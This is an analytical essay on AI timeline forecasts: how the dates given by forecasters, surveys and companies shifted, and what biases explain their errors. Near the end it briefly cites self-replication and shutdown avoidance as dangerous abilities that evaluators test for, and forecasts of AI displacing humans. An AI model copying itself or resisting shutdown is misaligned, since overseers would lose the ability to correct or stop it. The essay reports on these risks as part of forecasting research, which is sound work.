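Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later. It is hard to think of news that would justify both changes, since machines that can do every task could also do every job. Both dates then moved much earlier within 14 months. Most of the respondents were different each time, so these aren't one group's revisions, and two changes are too few to establish a pattern.

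Very little of this forecast can be checked yet. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive, the outcome they thought far more likely. The 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, and experts gave 9%. AGI would count as existing if Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, affirmed that it did. The deadline is still four years away. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives the superforecasters' dates little weight because they predate ChatGPT and because the same people's forecasts about computing power were badly wrong.

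The superforecasters' other answers varied greatly with the definition. They gave a 50% chance that a system meeting criteria much like those for Metaculus' general AGI would exist by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI that was cheap enough to replace human labour entirely or that transformed the economy as much. They gave a 3.75% chance to a year in which world output grew by more than 15%.

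The last figure also fits poorly with the superforecasters' forecasts about hardware and spending. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. With the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, it gives about a 35% chance by 2070, more than nine times their direct answer. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the superforecasters may have thought the model was wrong, but one of the figures must be far from what they would defend.

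### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on "AI 2027", have kept an unusually full record of how their forecasts have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI they gave up to January 2026. They now define AGI as AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Some of the early figures are for similar milestones, and Lifland estimated Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probability Kokotajlo had given for arrival by 2040.

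| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

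Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, including once in mid-2024. His notes suggest that his first date was too late. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI were biased towards them, and in 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. Lifland and Kokotajlo then both moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo made his first change that year largely because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

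The Guardian and other newspapers exaggerated the delay in the AI 2027 forecasts by comparing the old most likely year for AGI with a new median. When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Probabilities for AGI have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median past the most likely year. Several newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions.

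The medians did move, however. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, partly because the authors expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 the project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, because time horizons were growing faster than the authors had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one.

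The largest recent change came on November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only an even chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

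Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of so much acceleration by November at under 4%. Either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and the forecasters are looking for faults in the model. The new dates are also not strictly comparable with those from January, because since August the project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Leaving out possible government intervention makes the dates earlier.

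Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the people who revised their dates in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so a report from METR should have surprised nobody. This is a fair criticism of anyone who believed the companies, but people who suspected them of exaggerating had good reason to wait for an outside estimate. Mowshowitz also worries about overreaction, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

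### The dates of company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have long given some of the earliest dates for AGI. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described laboratory leaders as expecting it in one to four years. Both statements put the latest date at about 2030.

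A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives revise their predictions to keep a breakthrough always the same distance away. The leaders' outer limit did not move later between the two dates, which is some evidence against this common complaint, but "within five years" is too loose a forecast to settle the matter.

Anthropic has made a more precise prediction, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly proven wrong by the middle of that year. The article also notes that Anthropic hasn't made clear how likely it considers arrival by early 2027, since only some of its statements imply a probability above 50%.

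A few of the leaders' shorter-term predictions have reached their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

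Todd (2026) rates the executives' forecasts more favourably in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that over the previous 18 months the executives were only slightly too optimistic, while experts and especially superforecasters expected too little progress. Developments that the executives predicted within six months took between six and 18 months. If longer forecasts were also off by a factor of up to three, developments predicted within five years could take up to 15, but nobody has tested that.

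### LEAP's dates and how much definitions matter

In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked panelists when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrived this century. The experts' median was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

News reports can easily miss the condition. Taken together, the experts' answers give AGI only a

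0.8 × 50% = 40%

chance by 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires 62.5% of the probability in the conditional forecast, which falls around 2057 or 2058.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question resolves only when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

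Requiring AI to meet the standard in every occupation could considerably delay the date when it counts as AGI. If there were 100 occupations and AI had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each by some date, it would have only a 37% chance of meeting it in all of them, assuming the outcomes were independent. The outcomes would not be independent, since one good model helps in many jobs, but a single occupation where AI fell short would be enough to leave the question unresolved.

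The cost condition probably matters less. Suppose the first system able to do all the work costs 50 times as much as a person. Its cost must fall tenfold, and if it halves every year that takes

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years.

A comparison with other forecasts from about the same time shows how far definitions go towards explaining the spread:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
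| Kokotajlo | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about mid-2029 |
| Metaculus users | Turing test, exams, programming and robotics | September 2032 |
| Lifland | Same as Kokotajlo | about mid-2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Same as LEAP superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |

The September 2032 figure is Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus median for March. Kokotajlo and Lifland require a higher level of skill than LEAP does, yet their dates are 14 to 21 years earlier. The cost limit and the vote could account for a few of those years. Most of the gap must come either from the requirement to cover every occupation or from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and model, but their dates were about four years apart. Sarma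 and colleagues also find that people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers one way to locate such disagreements, by comparing people's dates for HLMI with their benchmark forecasts. People in AI Digest's survey who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI can consistently expect rapid benchmark gains and a late date for it.

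The same LEAP survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The experts gave a combined 35% chance to the top two levels, which compare AI with agriculture or the rise of humans. They gave AGI by 2039 only about a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%). The two answers are consistent if AI can transform society before it meets LEAP's strict definition of AGI.

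### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would then choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

In November 2025 a critic objected that the slow scenario was very ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Metaculus users did not expect such household robots until mid-2032. The survey had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, and the label "slow" may have led panelists to treat it as a minimum.

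One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The reply is reasonable, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expected near-human assistants or from someone who expected almost no progress.

The critic also objected, as mentioned earlier, that the institute had reported an expected share of votes as the chance of rapid progress. The two can differ. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of a world in which 90% of the panel votes "rapid", and an 80% chance of one in which 10% does. The right answer to LEAP's question is

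0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%,

although this panelist gives only a 20% chance to most of the panel choosing "rapid". The two figures are certain to match only if the panel will be unanimous.

The author at first defended the wording, explaining that a vote lets the institute reward accuracy when no objective measure exists. By early December 2025, the institute's report and announcement described the 23% as an expected share of the panel. This description is accurate, but nobody can work out from the published averages what probability the experts would have given. The 2026 survey avoids this problem for AGI by having respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

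## What explains the errors

Critics of AI forecasts often point to the forecasters' motives, saying that enthusiasts want AI to come soon, that companies need investors, or that sceptics have a reputation to protect. Each motive should push forecasts in a particular direction, so we can check whether the errors people made went that way. We should also check explanations that involve no motive, such as ignoring a trend or misreading a question, against the errors.

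| Explanation | Errors we would expect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on recent trends | Forecasts too low where progress is fast, too high where it is slow | Strong |
| Unclear questions | Dates that shift with the wording, disputed outcomes | Strong, mainly for general AI |
| Bold predictions spread further | Published predictions earlier than typical opinion | Good, but only for collections of public claims |
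| Benchmarks rise faster than practical effects | Benchmark forecasts too low, forecasts of effects too high | Mixed |
| Optimists join the field | Specialists' dates too early | Weak as an account of the errors |
| Hype and incentives | Early dates from people who gain by them | Weak, except for some company leaders |
| Herding | Shared errors and narrow ranges | Plausible, barely tested |
| Contrarianism | Late dates from people known for doubt | Plausible, untested |

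### Trends and base rates

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's participants expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much in carbon capture. Inattention to recent trends can explain both errors. In 2022, benchmark scores were rising steeply, while companies were capturing almost no carbon from the air. An algorithm that continued each trend beat the typical participant.

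Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, compares the participants' forecasts for two of the main drivers of AI progress with estimates that Epoch AI based on past trends:

| Yearly growth | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Efficiency of training | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

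The participants' written reasons show why their forecasts were low. One team noted that the efficiency of training image-recognition programs had improved 44-fold, and wrote that such rates "usually revert to the mean". Another team suspected that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off".

Some of this caution was sensible. The spending forecasts ran to 2050, and if costs grew by 91% a year, a training run that cost $60 million in 2024 would cost more than $1,000 trillion by then. The efficiency question also concerned image recognition, while Epoch AI's estimate covered language models too. But the superforecasters' spending forecasts were too low even in the short run. Their median forecast for the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million.

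The superforecasters' low figures explain only part of why they expect transformative AI so late. Epoch AI's model gives a 76% chance of it by 2070 with Epoch AI's own figures, and 53% with the superforecasters' figures. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%, so most of the gap must come from doubts about the model itself, including its assumption that enough computing power would lead to transformative AI.

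Misjudging one trend can make a forecast wrong by years, as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AGI shows. She predicted AGI in the 2050s by estimating how much computing power it would need and how fast developers would acquire it. That date now looks about 20 years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Together with smaller errors, this led her to forecast that "effective" computing power (the amount available, adjusted for efficiency) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

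A simplified version of the calculation shows the effect. If AGI needs a trillion (10¹²) times as much effective computing power as developers have at the start, the wait is

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years

at the growth rate Cotra expected, and

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years

at the actual rate. Correcting only the figure for algorithms brings the wait down to about 13 years.

Cotra started from the same 44-fold improvement in image recognition efficiency that the XPT team discussed. That improvement implies a gain of about 1.7 times a year, but she used a lower rate because researchers can improve performance on a narrow test more easily than general ability. Her forecast would have been more accurate, though still too low, if she had left the rate unchanged. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition had become an easy task.

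Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend too far, as some of AI Digest's respondents did on SWE-bench Verified. For short deadlines, past rates are often a good guide. The LEAP experts' forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems almost matched the historical rate of solutions, and anyone who applied that rate to a single year before 2026 would have scored well.

### Unclear questions and practical effects

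Question wording changes researchers' dates for general AI more than any known difference between groups of researchers does. Their dates for when AI could do all tasks and when it could do all occupations are at least 60 years apart. This gap, the subject of *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, appears within each survey, so neither selection nor hype can explain it.

Resolution rules can also make good forecasts look wrong, as with Polymarket's contract on the Mathematical Olympiad. But unclear rules can't explain the largest benchmark errors, because Hypermind's forecasters knew exactly what a score on MATH meant.

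Another possible explanation is that AI improves faster on tests than in ordinary use. Forecasters who expect both to improve at the same rate would then underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical effects. Metaculus users made roughly these errors, and forecasters also overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory.

By contrast, AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI company revenue. They were also overconfident about it, since their 80% ranges contained the actual revenue only 58% of the time, compared with 81% for the benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data for extrapolating trends in AI's practical effects. That would explain errors in either direction, including their overestimate of public concern about AI.

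### Optimists in the field

People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the dates researchers predict for human-level AI are therefore probably too early. The effect should be strongest among AGI researchers, who work on human-level AI directly.

The main evidence comes from 95 public predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed them and concluded that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one option, rather than whether that person was an expert.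 Several people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

AI Impacts then removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions, and sorted the forecasters by occupation. The groups look quite different. The medians below are from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, and the other column gives Armstrong's recalculation.

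| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% |

The samples since 2000 are small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups. The dates also depend on how the analysts read vague statements. Armstrong took the middle of any range, so he recorded "within 100 years" as about 50 years, while AI Impacts recorded it as 100. Their medians for the cleaned collection differ by seven years and their means by 21.

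The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers could exist because optimists choose to work on AGI, or because AGI researchers know more about the subject. AI Impacts accepts that the data can't rule out the second explanation. If selection is the cause, the error could be as large as the gap. But correcting for it by adding two decades to the AGI researchers' date would have put it in the 2050s, well after the dates Metaculus users now give.

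The XPT provides better evidence that specialists tend to be optimistic, because its experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. But even the experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Selection may therefore make specialists' forecasts more optimistic without causing most of their errors about AI, which have been underestimates.

Epoch AI checked whether people who expect AGI soon are worse at forecasting the coming year. Respondents to AI Digest's survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 for their forecasts on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better. The gap is tiny, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and two equally skilled groups would differ by at least that much by chance 39% of the time.

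The test's five benchmarks all cover only a single year. Most respondents on both sides already followed AI closely, so the test can't show how enthusiasts differ from everyone else.

### Which predictions people remember

People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so published predictions can skew early. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. Someone who collected the predictions from all ten books would find a median in the 2020s, although the median of all ten authors' expectations is around 2050.

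People who collect predictions can also add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

Surveys should be less skewed toward striking predictions than public statements are, because they also include people who have nothing striking to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts estimates that the overall effect of this bias is less than a decade, though it calls this a very rough figure.

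The effect may have shaped the field's reputation. Six public predictions in the collection date from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which is the median for the full collection. The probability of that by luck is 1/2⁶, or 1.6%. Yet in a 1970s survey of 63 researchers, the median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats the survey as substantial evidence that researchers of the time were no more optimistic than modern ones. The survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the true median may have been lower.

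AI Impacts also points out that lists of failed predictions are misleading for a related reason. Short-range predictions come due first, so they are overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all of the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of the 20-year ones and one-third of the 30-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up a third of the total but half of the failures. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions looked like all the others and inferred that recent ones probably shared their flaws. The resemblance doesn't support that inference, because early failures should include too many short-range predictions.

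Recent records show the same contrast between public claims and complete sets of answers. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata (Jessica Taylor) collected overestimated AI progress, while Hypermind's crowd and the XPT's participants, whose organisers kept every answer, underestimated it on benchmarks. But the types of question also differ. Taylor's list contains many specific events with short deadlines, and the Metaculus community as a whole has also tended to expect such events too soon.

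A reader of Taylor's review suggested a way to separate the two effects. A program could collect and score every checkable prediction, including the dull ones, that about 100 prominent AI commentators had made over the past couple of years.

### Hype and incentives

If money and attention drive forecasts, the people who gain most from excitement about AI should give the earliest dates and miss most often. Company leaders partly fit this pattern. Musk and Amodei were too early in their predictions for 2025, but Hassabis was nearly right about the date for the Navier–Stokes problem.

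People with less commercial interest in AI made similar mistakes. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would probably arrive that year, and Taylor graded this as "likely false". In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers in industry and at universities gave similar dates, although those in industry presumably have more to gain from investment in AI.

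Hype also doesn't explain the errors in AI Digest's revenue forecasts, since hype about AI as a business should have made them too high. Some respondents even gave incentives too much weight and wrongly expected labs to hide high scores on hacking tasks.

Armstrong and Sotala tested an older theory that self-interest leads people to predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected end of life. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' age and the predicted wait. The theory implies a strong negative correlation, because someone of 60 should name a much nearer date than someone of 30, but the correlation was −0.017, or practically none. A reader of Taylor's review had wondered whether older researchers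 expect AI later, and this result does not support that idea either.

The other theory is that forecasters place AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found that dates in roughly that range were common, with 21 of 62 predictions in one group and 13 of 33 in the other falling 16 to 25 years ahead. The typical predicted wait has also changed little over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead was only 0.13.

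Predicting that AGI is always the same number of years away is suspicious, but it isn't enough to show that forecasters are self-interested. They would also do this if they thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, or if they habitually picked numbers that sounded reasonable. To detect self-interest, researchers would need to compare forecasts from people with the same knowledge but different stakes, or the same person's public and private forecasts.

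Accusations of hype are also a poor guide to which forecasts are wrong. Astral Codex Ten recalls that critics accused Cotra of hype and scaremongering, when the main fault of her report was that its forecast date was too late.

### Professional doubt

Scepticism can attract readers and invitations just as excitement can. A commentator known for doubting AI might lose followers by conceding too much, and so might give dates that are too late. Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis with a free choice of stops fits this account, but Marcus's correct forecast about the ten tasks for 2025 does not. Neither case shows whether reputation influenced the forecast, since a commentator known for doubting AI may have good reasons to doubt it.

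A bet reveals more about a forecaster's beliefs than an article does, but only if accepting the odds requires confidence. Marcus can expect to profit from his bet with Brundage if he thinks Brundage has more than a 9% chance of losing. He could therefore accept those odds whether he is deeply sceptical or thinks AI will probably succeed.

A more common habit is to dismiss whatever AI companies say about their own progress. The companies do have a reason to exaggerate, but a biased statement can still be informative. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a lab is close to a breakthrough. The lab's leaders would announce this 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were not. After an announcement, the chance becomes

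(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

It makes sense to ignore an AI leader's announcement that a milestone is near only if the leader would be equally likely to make it whether or not the milestone was near. Many of the LEAP panelists who gave AI little chance of solving a Millennium problem ignored or dismissed Hassabis's statement. Other forecasters had good reason to discount Musk's predictions, because his earlier ones had not come true by the dates he gave.

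Correcting for other people's enthusiasm can also cause errors. Lifland's 2021 median forecast for AGI was 2060, partly because of such a correction, which now seems too large.

### Herding and failure to agree

Herding means moving towards other people's forecasts without learning anything new. It makes a group look more certain than it should. Suppose five people predict benchmark scores of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and each then moves halfway to the median. Their new forecasts are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The median is still 40%, but the range is half as wide, so a result of 58% would now fall outside it.

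The Metaculus community's ranges on AI questions were too narrow. Copying may be part of the reason, since users can see the current community prediction for most of the time a question is open. But the ranges would also be too narrow if each user were overconfident independently. Analysts could estimate how much copying contributes by comparing forecasts made before and after the site reveals the community prediction on each question.

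The XPT is closer to an experiment, because participants forecast alone before they saw anyone else's forecasts. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark, where the evidence was concrete. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 barely converged in four months of argument.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when their forecasts would not be tested soon. In support of this, those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

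Some participants blamed the format instead. One thought that dividing people into teams had encouraged tribal stubbornness, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects and wanted calls. The institute's next project partly tests that complaint. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They had eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

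In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

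Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably did not come from misunderstanding. They also agreed about AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group thought the arrival of a more intelligent species is often fatal for others.

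The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

These results are evidence against herding between opposing groups, but people may still follow their own side. Participants in both groups said they would change their forecasts considerably if their peers did. The institute thinks they would mostly be making a reasonable inference, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. Social pressure could also explain it, and the project could not separate the two. Either way, people who wait for their peers will tend to revise late and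 together. Many forecasters did revise their dates together after METR's report on Anthropic's progress in November 2026, although independent reactions to the same news would have produced much the same pattern.
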